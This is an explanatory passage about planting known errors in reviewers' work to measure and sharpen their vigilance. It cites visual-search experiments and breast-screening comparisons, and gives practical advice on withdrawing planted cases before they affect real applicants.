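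The planted cases may sharpen people's attention as well as measure it. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 per cent of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, made the students better at finding it in the rest, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each had appeared among the added displays. An office that plants only typing errors may therefore make its staff better at finding typing errors but not other kinds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening.

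When a wrong number is planted in a file to test the reviewer, the software must withdraw it as soon as the reviewer submits the file, so that it never affects a real applicant. Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. Otherwise, the first person to discover one may conclude that the model is much worse than it is.
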